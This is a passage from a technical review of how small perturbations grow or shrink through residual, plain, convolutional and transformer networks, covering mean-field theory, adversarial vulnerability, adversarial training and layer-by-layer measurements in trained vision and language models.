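Yang and Schoenholz (2017) extended the calculation to residual blocks in *Mean Field Residual Networks*. The branch of each block multiplies its input by a random matrix, applies φ, and multiplies the result by a second random matrix whose entries have variance σ_v²/N. If χ now denotes the mean squared gain of the branch, σ_v²σ_w² E[φ′(h)²], then that of the whole block is 1 + χ, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The cross term between the skip path and the branch averages to zero because the weights have mean zero.

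A plain layer's factor χ can be above or below 1, but a residual block's factor 1 + χ is never below 1. Random residual networks therefore do not have vanishing gradients and, on average, do not shrink perturbations. How fast perturbations grow depends on the activation function, as the table shows for l layers or blocks.

| Network | Mean squared signal | Squared length of a small perturbation | Two distinct inputs |
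|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, tanh | settles at a constant | grows or shrinks exponentially with l | approach a fixed angle exponentially fast |
| Residual, tanh | grows in proportion to l | grows like exp(A√l) | approach a fixed angle at a polynomial rate |
| Residual, ReLU | grows exponentially with l | grows exponentially at the same rate | approach the same direction, with 1 − cosine falling like 1/l² |

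The square root in the tanh row comes from saturation. Each branch adds a bounded amount to the signal, so after l blocks the mean squared signal is proportional to l and the sums inside the branch have a typical size of √l. Only units with sums near zero have a noticeable slope, and their share falls like 1/√l, so χ does too. Adding up these contributions gives an exponent proportional to √l. Quadrupling the depth therefore doubles the exponent in a tanh residual network but quadruples it in a chaotic plain network.

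In a ReLU network, activations do not saturate, and each block multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2. This factor is 2.27 for the values Yang and Schoenholz simulated, σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, and the activations exceeded the largest number the computer could represent after around 100 layers. The signal grows at the same rate, so a small perturbation stays the same size relative to the signal, whereas in the tanh network the perturbation grows faster than the signal.

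The factor 1 + χ can also be used to compare the contributions of different routes. Over n blocks, (1 + χ)ⁿ expands into one term for each possible number of branches on a route. With 48 blocks and χ = 0.1, the largest term comes from routes through four branches. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured these contributions in an untrained residual network with 48 blocks and a width of 256. Short routes, which consist mostly of skip connections, dominated the Jacobian, and weaker branches increased the share contributed by even shorter routes. Veit and colleagues had found that short routes also dominated in a trained ResNet.

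Transformers add normalization inside each branch. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that normalization removes the part of a perturbation that lies along the signal, because that part only changes the signal's length. The skip connection still carries this part forward. A perturbation can therefore persist and grow along the residual stream even though no attention or feed-forward layer receives an unusually large input.

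### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the gain per layer over an infinitely deep network. Perturbations grow exponentially if the exponent is positive, shrink exponentially if it is negative, and do neither if it is zero. Different directions can have different exponents, but almost every perturbation eventually grows or shrinks at the rate set by the largest.

In an infinitely wide plain network, the largest exponent is half the logarithm of χ. In narrower networks it falls below this value, because a few unusually large gains raise the mean square without raising the typical gain. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) derives the exponents for plain networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of zeroing them. He initialization gives an exponent of zero only in the limit of infinite width. For ordinary ReLU layers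 with 100 units and χ = 1, the exponent is roughly −0.0125, so a typical perturbation shrinks by half over 55 layers.

Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, used the same tool to compare layers with Jacobian A to residual blocks with Jacobian I + A. He proved that the skip connection brings the exponents closer to zero, their value for the identity. He assumes that the layers are independent and identically distributed, that their Jacobians are invertible, and that the signal converges with depth. The activation function must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU.

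The last step of the proof is that the average logarithm of the gain is lower with the skip connection than without it, which is not true in general. If every layer multiplies perturbations by 0.1, the exponent is −2.30 without a skip connection and 0.10 with one, so the skip connection raises the exponent but brings it closer to zero. If every layer multiplies them by 0.9, the exponent rises from −0.11 to 0.64, farther from zero. In mean-field terms, 1 + χ is closer to neutral than χ only when χ is below about 0.62. Skip connections therefore stabilize a network whose branches are weak but worsen growth if its layers already had a gain near 1.

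### Input dimension

So far the gain has been a ratio of lengths. An attacker with an L-infinity limit can change every input by up to ε, and the damage then depends on how many inputs there are. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that at initialization this damage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, d, for a very wide class of architectures. They assume that:

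- each ReLU unit is active with probability one half, independently of the weights;
- every weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, as in He initialization;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights at the same unit are uncorrelated;
- the units form layers that no path crosses twice;
- every input has the same statistics of connections along its paths to the output.

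The proof starts from the fact that the derivative of an output with respect to one input is a sum over all paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise. When the sum is squared, the cross terms between different paths average to zero because the paths split at some unit and continue through two uncorrelated weights. The mean squared derivative is therefore the sum of the paths' mean squares. Each unit with k inputs multiplies a path's mean square by 2/k for its weight and 1/2 for its ReLU, or 1/k overall.

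Each of these products of factors 1/k is also the probability of following that path in a random walk that starts at the output and moves backward, choosing one incoming connection at random at each unit. The walk must end at some input, so the probabilities of all paths sum to 1, and by symmetry the walk reaches each of the d inputs with probability 1/d. Each derivative therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, regardless of depth, width or wiring. An attacker who moves all d inputs by ε in the right directions changes the output by about d × ε/√d = ε√d.

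The effect of a fixed change per pixel grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 × 32, so the same change per pixel has seven times the effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had predicted growth in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights, which shrink in proportion to 1/√d under standard initialization.

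The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual ones, because an identity skip connection has a fixed weight of 1 instead of a random one. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) later derived the whole Jacobian for both plain and residual networks. In a wide ReLU network with L layers, each entry is normally distributed with variance χᴸ/d for a plain network and (1 + χ)ᴸ/d for a residual one. The dependence on √d remains, and the skip connections add a factor that grows with depth. With χ = 1 and 20 blocks, the residual network's output changes about 1,000 times as much as the plain network's. Without biases, its outputs are also about 1,000 times as large, so this factor alone does not make its predictions easier to change.

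Average pooling reduces the gradient because its weights are fixed and small. Each pooling step that averages groups of four values halves the gradient's length.

### Adversarial examples in untrained networks

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that small perturbations flip the prediction of a random plain network when the predicted class is the sign of the output. A large change in the output would not guarantee this, because it can leave the sign the same. The network has a fixed number of layers and no biases, and its widths can vary greatly as long as none is extremely small compared with the largest.

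For an input of length √d, with high probability the output has at most constant magnitude and the gradient has at least constant length. If the network were exactly linear, a step of constant length against the gradient would flip the output's sign. The step's length relative to the input's is of order 1/√d, which is 0.26% times a constant for an image with 150,528 values.

The proof is difficult because ReLU units switch on and off as the input is perturbed, which changes the gradient. Most of the proof shows that the gradient barely changes within a sufficiently large ball around the input. The narrowest layer before a given point in the network is crucial because it limits how many dimensions the image of that ball can have. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this work to convolutional networks with random weights.

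The constants grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem weakens as networks get deeper. Bartlett and colleagues proved the opposite result for extremely deep random ReLU networks, which are so close to constant that their output has the same sign for every input and no adversarial examples exist. Each ReLU layer shrinks the angle θ between two signals, on average to θ − θ²/(3π) when θ is small. Two inputs one radian apart are about 0.09 radians apart after 100 layers, but a perturbation that starts at 0.01 radians is still at 0.009, because small angles shrink proportionally more slowly.

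Such a network's robustness has no practical use because the network gives every image the same label. The theorem also requires at least d³ layers, or 29 billion for an image of 32 × 32 pixels. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between these extremes.

### Initialization and conflicting bounds

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures the average first-order change in the output when the input moves to a random point within an L2 distance ε. This average is a poor guide to the effect of attacks, because a random direction changes a single output by only about 1/√d as much as the gradient direction does, where d is the input dimension.

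They consider plain ReLU networks in the lazy regime, where training hardly moves the weights. Let L be the number of layers, m the width, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. Under He initialization, the average change divided by ε is at most a constant times

√(L³m/d) e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d).

Under LeCun initialization, the bound has an extra factor of 0.707^(L−2). At 20 layers this factor is 0.002, which suggests that depth makes the network 500 times as robust.

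Most of that apparent robustness comes from the shrinking scale of the signal. A ReLU layer with σ_w² = 1 typically multiplies a perturbation by 0.707, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor. Because these networks have no biases, dividing every weight by √2 turns a He network into a LeCun network with exactly the same predictions and adversarial examples. The LeCun network then has to regain the lost scale in training to fit its labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the shrinking signal makes deep networks with LeCun initialization hard to train, and describe a trade-off between robustness and training difficulty.

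Under He initialization, depth makes the bound worse. When L³ is large compared with m, the first term dominates and grows like L^1.5, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 2.8. The first term rises with width until m reaches L³/2 (4,000 units for 20 layers), then falls toward zero. In very wide networks the bound no longer depends on depth, which matches the mean-field result for χ = 1.

Zhu and colleagues compare their result with two 2021 bounds, one by Wu et al. and one by Huang et al. (these are different groups from the Wu et al. of *Skip Connections Matter* and the Huang et al. of DenseNet). All three bounds in the table are for the same measure and a third initialization, which also has χ = 1. The values are for 20 layers and ten outputs and omit the unknown constant factors.

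| Bound | Formula | m = 1,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang et al. | 2^((3L−5)/2) √m | 6 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Wu et al. | L² m^(1/3) √(log m) + √(mL) | 11,000 | 150,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues | √(L³m/o) e^(−m/L³) + 1 | 790 | 1 |

All three formulas are upper bounds, so they can all hold for the same network even though they appear to conflict on whether depth does exponential or polynomial harm and whether width does any. A bound that rises with width does not show that sensitivity rises with width. For an untrained network with this initialization, the mean-field calculation gives a value of about 1 at any depth, so the large numbers come from either the allowance for training or looseness in the proofs.

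The bound of Wu et al. also holds only if m/(log m)⁶ is at least L¹². For 20 layers, this requires more than 4 × 10¹⁵ units per layer, so the bound doesn't apply to either width in the table.

### Adversarial training of plain and residual networks

Kumano and colleagues asked what happens to a random network once adversarial training begins. They add to the ordinary loss an adversarial loss, defined as the largest change in the output that a perturbation of size up to ε can cause. From the Jacobian they derive an upper bound on it:

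- for a plain network, εβχ^(L/2);
- for a residual network, εβ(1 + χ)^(L/2).

Here β depends only on the choice of norms and the numbers of inputs and outputs. It equals √(2d/π) if the L-infinity norm measures both the perturbation and the change in the output. In tests on untrained plain networks, the bound was close to the damage actual attacks caused.

The rest of the analysis uses this bound in place of the adversarial loss. The bound increases with the size of the weights, so gradient descent shrinks them. For a plain ReLU network of width N that starts at χ = 1, the mean squared gain at training time t is

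χ(t) = 1 − εβt/(2N).

Wider networks have smaller individual weights and more of them to share the reduction, and χ falls more slowly.

Even a small reduction in χ matters in a deep plain network, because the squared gradient that reaches the first layer is proportional to χᴸ, where L is the number of layers. Kumano and colleagues count a network as untrainable once this factor falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.0001. That happens when χ falls to about 0.63 with 20 layers, or 0.79 with 40. The time until failure is proportional to the width and, for deep networks, roughly inversely proportional to the depth. Starting at exactly χ = 1, the best choice for ordinary training, delays failure but does not prevent it.

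In a residual network, the corresponding factor is (1 + χ)ᴸ. Adversarial training shrinks the weights, which moves this factor toward 1, so the gradients become more stable and cannot vanish.

In adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.3, a 20-layer plain network could not fit its training data at a width of 256 but could at 512. With ordinary training, networks of every depth and width that Kumano and colleagues tried reached high accuracy. The theory does not predict exactly where the boundary between trainable and untrainable networks lies, because it contains a time limit that the researchers could not derive. They found that a value of 160 fits the experiments well.

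They also derived how adversarial training affects a plain network's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. Their measure is the Fisher–Rao norm, which reflects how strongly the outputs respond when all weights change in proportion to their size. Up to constant factors, it equals

L − tL²/N,

where L is the depth, N the width and t the training time. The first term is L because each layer initially contributes the same amount. The second contains L² because each of the L contributions is proportional to χᴸ, which falls at a rate proportional to L/N. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the initial capacity but makes it decline four times as fast, and the width must quadruple to compensate. Kumano and colleagues derive a related decline for residual networks, so skip connections solve the problem of vanishing gradients without removing the need for width.

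### After training

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, which violates the assumptions of all these results, but some conclusions still hold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. The sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on d and, when strong enough, removed it, but also reduced accuracy. Copying pixels adds inputs without adding information, but the dependence was much the same when they shrank real photographs instead.

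They also found that, over time, the gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images. They suggest that networks may return to something like their initial behaviour away from the training data. If so, theories of random weights could be more relevant to new inputs than to familiar ones.

Yang and Schoenholz tested whether their theory of untrained residual networks could predict accuracy after training on MNIST. For tanh networks, it correctly predicted the largest weight variance that still gave good accuracy at each depth, which was inversely proportional to depth. For ReLU networks, accuracy was highest when distances between inputs grew as much as possible without numerical overflow. Low gain at initialization therefore doesn't imply high accuracy after training, but they did not measure robustness. Their networks had no convolutions or batch normalization, and they caution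 that the results may not apply to the ResNets used in practice.

The formulas for adversarial training hold for a shorter time. Kumano and colleagues found that the weight variance matched their prediction early in training, but some of their theoretical results became less accurate as training continued. In their fully connected networks, width still improved robustness at the end of training. They note that Wu et al. saw no such benefit in residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and suggest that width adds capacity but also makes a network less stable, and that the data and architecture determine which effect is larger.

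Near-linearity is less certain to survive training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks have adversarial examples for the same reason as random ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that trained networks are less linear along the attack direction than along a random direction, which suggests that near-linearity is at best an incomplete explanation for them.

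In *Early learning in large residual networks*, Narovlansky and Hanin (2026) calculated how the outputs and internal activations of simple residual networks change over the first few steps of training. They concluded that when inputs have many dimensions, the mean-field limit is surprisingly rigid and may be too simple a model of how networks learn features.

For skip connections, the most important assumption is that the cross term averages to zero. Training can make this average positive or negative, so a trained block's mean squared gain can be well above 1 + χ, or below 1.

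## Measurements inside trained networks

Researchers can measure how a perturbation changes as it passes through a trained network without making assumptions about the network's weights. They run the network on an input with and without the perturbation and compare the activations at each layer, or they compute the layers' Jacobians at that input. These measurements include any cross terms that training has created. Unlike worst-case bounds, they cover only the networks, inputs and perturbation directions tested.

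### Error amplification

An early measurement came from a defence that did not work as expected. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained networks to remove adversarial noise from ImageNet photographs before passing them to the classifier Inception V3. One denoiser was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer. The other was a U-net, which adds connections that carry fine detail past that layer. The table shows the results for attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16.

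| Image given to the classifier | L1 distance from the clean image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Attacked, then cleaned by the autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| Attacked, then cleaned by the U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-net removed 62% of the distance, but accuracy did not improve. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net, yet accuracy more than doubled. The size of the input error therefore poorly predicted how much accuracy fell.

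To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the change in each layer's activations, divided by the size of the clean activations. The small perturbation that the U-net left behind grew from layer to layer and became large in the top layers, which they called the error amplification effect. Larger activations in later layers cannot explain this growth, because the measure is relative to their size. They then trained the denoiser to minimize the difference in the classifier's top-layer outputs instead of the difference in pixels, and this version won a competition for defences. The attacks in the table took account of the classifier but not the denoiser, so the accuracies do not measure how well either denoiser would work against an attacker who knew about it.

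### Singular values of trained residual blocks

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019), Rothauge, Hu and colleagues computed the Jacobians of individual residual blocks in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-10. A Jacobian's singular values are its gains along a set of perpendicular directions.

Most of the singular values were 1. When Rothauge and colleagues multiplied the skip path by a constant, the cluster at 1 moved to that constant, so the cluster comes from the skip connection. Every block they show also had a fair number of singular values above 1 and some at 0. The zeros are possible because these ResNets apply a ReLU after the addition, which can erase a perturbation carried by the skip connection.

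The singular values hardly differed between images but depended on the weights. When one block had random weights of the same norm, the cluster at 1 disappeared. The cluster was widest for an even mix of trained and random weights, possibly because such a mix has only about 71% of the original norm, which makes the branch weaker.

The cluster of singular values at 1 disappears when blocks are stacked. Each network has three stages, and the Jacobian of a whole stage had a few very large singular values instead. Modest gains in each block can therefore compound in a few directions.

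Rothauge and colleagues also followed two kinds of perturbation through ResNet-110 for ten images: an FGSM attack, and random noise of the same length. Both mostly grew in the first two stages, the attack faster. In the third stage the noise shrank, while the attack perturbation jumped sharply near the end. This is surprising at first, because the last blocks had fewer singular values above 1 than earlier ones. The explanation is the perturbation's direction. If a share sᵢ of its squared length lies along the direction with singular value σᵢ, then

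gain² = s₁σ₁² + s₂σ₂² + …

Suppose a block stretches one direction fivefold and leaves the rest unchanged. A perturbation with 1% of its squared length in that direction has a gain of 1.11, but one with 50% has a gain of 3.6. In the last blocks, the attack perturbation, unlike the random noise, had lined up with the directions of largest gain. The linear approximation estimated the perturbation's growth in each block well. It is unclear whether other attacks behave this way. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, which depends directly on the final activations, so some late growth is expected.

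### A few large shifts

In a larger comparison, *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tested two residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and two plain ones (VGG-11 and VGG-13) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet, for 12 combinations in all. At each stage, the researchers computed the mean squared change per activation and divided it by the value at the previous stage. They set a limit for each ratio at the mean plus three standard deviations of its values under harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise).

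Attacked images exceeded at least one limit 87.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for images with harmless changes. For an attacked image, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all the ratios on average. Averaged separately, the results for residual and plain networks are almost the same.

| | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes that exceed a limit | 3.5% | 3.6% |
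| Attacked images that exceed a limit | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Share of the largest ratio | 70.6% | 69.8% |

Skip connections therefore do not seem to prevent sudden amplification. But each network's limits are based on its own response to harmless changes, so the table does not show that the two families amplify attacks equally in absolute terms.

The 70% figure also overstates how concentrated the growth is, because it is based on the sum of the layers' growth ratios, although growth multiplies across layers. With ratios of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 63% of the sum but only 53% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale.

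The place where the largest ratio occurred most often varied by dataset. It was the final classification layer in all four networks on CIFAR-10, and the step into the last convolutional stage on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it was again the last stage for the ResNets, but the first for the VGGs. Part of this pattern may come from dividing by the number of activations. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, 512 activations feed the classification layer. If the total squared change stays the same through that layer, the squared change per activation rises about 51-fold with ten class scores but falls by about half with 1,000.

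Some attacks do not need a large shift. Every ratio stayed within its limit for about 24% of images attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method and 20% of those attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but for only 0.1% of those attacked with PGD.

Yun and colleagues built a detector on the same idea. It reconstructs the activations of intermediate layers from those of the last layers, checks for large errors, and also tests how stable the output is. It detected standard attacks well. But when they optimized an attack against both the classifier and the detector, it fooled both on 77% to 79% of the images that a ResNet-110 had classified correctly, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images. In almost every successful attack they examined, the change that would best fool the classifier conflicted with the one that would lower the reconstruction error. Attackers can therefore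 often avoid leaving a conspicuous trace inside the network, but doing so makes the attack harder.

### Which layer is responsible

A perturbation may become large in one layer even though a different layer makes the network vulnerable. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a way to identify the layers responsible, which treats the first few layers as a feature extractor. The method takes two images and finds the smallest perturbations that make the extractor's outputs identical. Later layers then cannot distinguish the perturbed images. If the perturbations are small and the images belong to different classes, this limits the robust accuracy of any classifier that uses those features.

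This method gives a perfect score to any extractor that never maps two inputs to the same output. A stack of residual blocks whose branches have Lipschitz constants below 1 therefore gets a perfect score, however much it amplifies perturbations. The method can attribute vulnerability only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, but intermediate layers of convolutional networks usually have far more activations than the image has pixels.

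*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) solves this by multiplying the features by a random matrix that reduces their dimension. Two images can then collide after any layer. They collide easily if the layer magnifies small perturbations much more than the difference between classes, so the score reflects how well the features are arranged as well as whether they preserve information.

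Another approach is to repair one layer and see whether the final prediction recovers. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* with ViT-B, a vision transformer whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. Their attack changes an image slightly so that its final representation matches that of a different image. Across 500 pairs of clean and attacked images, the representations were very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8 and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11. In the late layers, the residual stream stayed more similar than the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, which is expected because it is a running sum that still contains the early outputs.

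The similarity measure was the cosine of the angle between the two representations, which makes early differences look smaller than they are. For example, two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 are separated by a distance equal to 45% of that length.

To repair the network, Islam and colleagues found the neurons that mattered for attacked images but not for clean ones, and multiplied those neurons' activations by a small factor such as 0.1. Repairing only late layers left accuracy near zero. Repairing layer 0 alone restored high accuracy, and repairing more layers as well changed little. In their main test, the method raised ViT-B's accuracy under this attack from 0% to 71.6% and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 88.0% to 85.7%.

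This result is consistent with small early changes growing in later layers, since a perturbation removed at the start cannot grow. It does not show that layer 0 causes the vulnerability, because layer 0 comes before all the others and a good repair there would work wherever the growth took place. Islam and colleagues also used examples of known attacks to choose the neurons, and they do not report testing the repaired network against an attack designed for it.

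### Jacobians of language models

Language models have much wider residual streams, and researchers have only recently computed their full Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed them for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages of text. They also measured OLMo before training, which separates the effects of training from those of the architecture.

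Subtracting the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, from each Jacobian isolates the branches. In Llama, the size of the remainder relative to the full Jacobian fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 near the end. If the cross term is near zero, these ratios correspond to a mean squared branch gain, χ, of about 13 and 0.37. The idea that a residual block barely changes a perturbation therefore fits Llama's late layers much better than its early ones.

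Fernando and Guitchounts also compared neighbouring layers. The output directions of one layer's strongest responses overlapped with the next layer's most sensitive input directions about as little as random directions would. Mismatches like this make products of spectral norms overestimate a network's total gain.

Even so, the product of all the Jacobians has much larger gain in some directions than in others. Its effective rank would be 4,096 for Llama if every direction had the same gain, and 1 if a single direction dominated. The measured value was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In OLMo, the effective rank for the whole network was about 326 before training and 42 after, so training creates most of the concentration.

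They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from one end of the network to the other, but the effective rank does not quite show that. A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate the output, either because they grow or because the rest fade. For example, if seven directions had a gain of 1,000 and all the others a gain of 1, the effective rank would be 7.1, even though no perturbation had shrunk.

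Another of their experiments suggests that growth is a large part of it. A matrix can amplify a perturbation even if its eigenvalues are small. For example, the only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) is 0.5, but the matrix turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5). Mathematicians call such a matrix non-normal. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part, which corresponds to the 10 in this example, from every layer's Jacobian without changing the eigenvalues. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4, and the size of the product fell by several orders of magnitude.

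### Activation plateaus and stable regions

A Jacobian describes how a network responds to very small perturbations. Larger changes to a language model's activations often have little effect until they reach a certain size. Researchers call the flat part of the response an activation plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mapped these plateaus in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of each of two prompts, then replaced one prompt's activation with a mixture of the two, shifting from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they measured how far the final layer's output had moved.

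One pair of prompts began with "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in". For this pair, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped partway along, and then stayed nearly constant again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts usually share a region.

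The test was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, the response was close to a straight line, so the architecture alone does not produce stable regions. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models.

These regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Crossing a single boundary in Qwen2-0.5B switched the sign of hundreds or thousands of gates, the units that control what passes through a feed-forward layer. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

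### Sensitivity to feature directions

A plateau can be wider in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether models are especially sensitive to directions that represent a concept in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). Their motivation was superposition, the hypothesis that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature then interferes slightly with the others. According to theory, a model that computes with such features must suppress this interference while still responding to the features themselves.

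Their main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, has five steps:

1. Take the residual stream after layer 2 at the last token of a short prompt. Call it a.
2. Rotate it by an angle α toward a chosen direction u, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. The result, cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u, has the same length as a.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the residual stream has moved at the second-to-last layer. Take the median over 30 prompts.
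4. Find the smallest angle at which this response passes a threshold. The threshold is half of the maximum response along the less responsive of the two directions under comparison.
5. Repeat for mixtures of the two directions, cos(φ) u₁ + sin(φ) u₂, and fit a curve to the angles.

If α₁ and α₂ are the angles needed along the two pure directions, the fitted curve is

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

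The exponent p measures how much harder it is to leave the plateau along a mixture of two directions than along either one alone. When p = 2, only the total size of the perturbation matters, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is. When p is very large, each direction has its own threshold, and moving along one does not help cross the other's. The table converts p into the size of an even mixture, measured by sin α, when both directions are equally sensitive.

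| p | Size needed, compared with a pure direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | the same |
| 2.3 | 4.6% larger |
| 3 | 12% larger |
| no upper limit | 41% larger |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained candidate feature directions in three ways. They computed contrastive directions by averaging the differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They took others from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into interpretable parts. They found the rest with MELBO, which searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers. As controls, they used random directions, average differences between unrelated activations, and the main directions of variation in the data.

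| Type of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions. Their p stayed above 2 in five more models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of response. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. For MELBO, the 95% confidence interval for p starts at 2.01.

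The difference from 2 matters in theory because at p = 2 a single matrix determines the sensitivity. Superposition would require more special directions than there are dimensions, which a single matrix cannot produce. In practice the effect is small, since at p = 2.3 a mixture needs to be only about 5% larger. The effect may be larger for the model's true features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the exact feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

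Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not claim that plateaus prove error correction. Plateaus could also come from some other learned robustness, or from a tendency to move unusual activations back toward familiar ones. In preliminary tests, searching for directions with a high p also found some that did not behave like features. They did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues noted may depend on the method or the model version.

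### Chaotic growth

In *Chaos in reason*, perturbations to language models grow and eventually change the generated text. The researchers experimented on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and repeated the layer-by-layer measurements on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion. The Jacobian of every attention layer had a spectral norm above 1. The feed-forward layers amplified randomly oriented perturbations on average, except in the first few layers. These measurements are for the attention and feed-forward branches alone, after normalization has rescaled their input.

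A small random change to one token's embedding (its input vector) grew quickly in the first layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, the size of the change was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which is very nearly linear. For the smallest perturbations, rounding errors hid the effect.

The researchers then let the model generate text from pairs of slightly different inputs, always choosing the most likely token. At first both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states could shrink. Once one token differed, the two texts separated quickly because the model reads its own output. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern.

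Limiting how far back each token could attend showed that attention carries the perturbation forward. When tokens could attend only to themselves, the texts never diverged, but with very short windows they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows they stayed identical, because the perturbed prompt left the window before it could change a token. With long windows they diverged after a delay.

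### Can both be true?

Plateaus suggest that language models suppress perturbations, while *Chaos in reason* suggests that they amplify them. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| Experiment | Perturbation | Followed through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | Up to the full distance between two prompts' activations | The remaining layers, one token | Flat, then a jump |
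| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Rotation toward a random or feature direction | The remaining layers, one token | Flat, then a rise that depends on direction |
| *Chaos in reason*, layers | Small and random | All layers, one pass | Growth, then a level stretch, then shrinkage |
| *Chaos in reason*, text | Random, with a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 | Many generated tokens | No visible change, then divergence |

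The perturbations differ greatly in size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma's output with rotations of up to 30 degrees, which move an activation by 52% of its length. A plateau means the response stays small over a long distance and then rises steeply. Any smooth network responds linearly to a small enough perturbation, whether its gain is 0.1 or 10, so the exponent of 0.993 is compatible with a plateau. A single matrix also determines the response in that linear range, so p has to be 2 there. p can exceed 2 only for perturbations large enough to leave the linear range.

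The two lines of work also use different measures. *Chaos in reason* reports the perturbation's absolute length across layers, but the signal can grow too. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that activations in Llama 3.1 8B get larger with depth, so a perturbation can grow while shrinking relative to the signal. When they moved the residual stream to artificial starting points, the lower layers tended to draw it back toward a common path.

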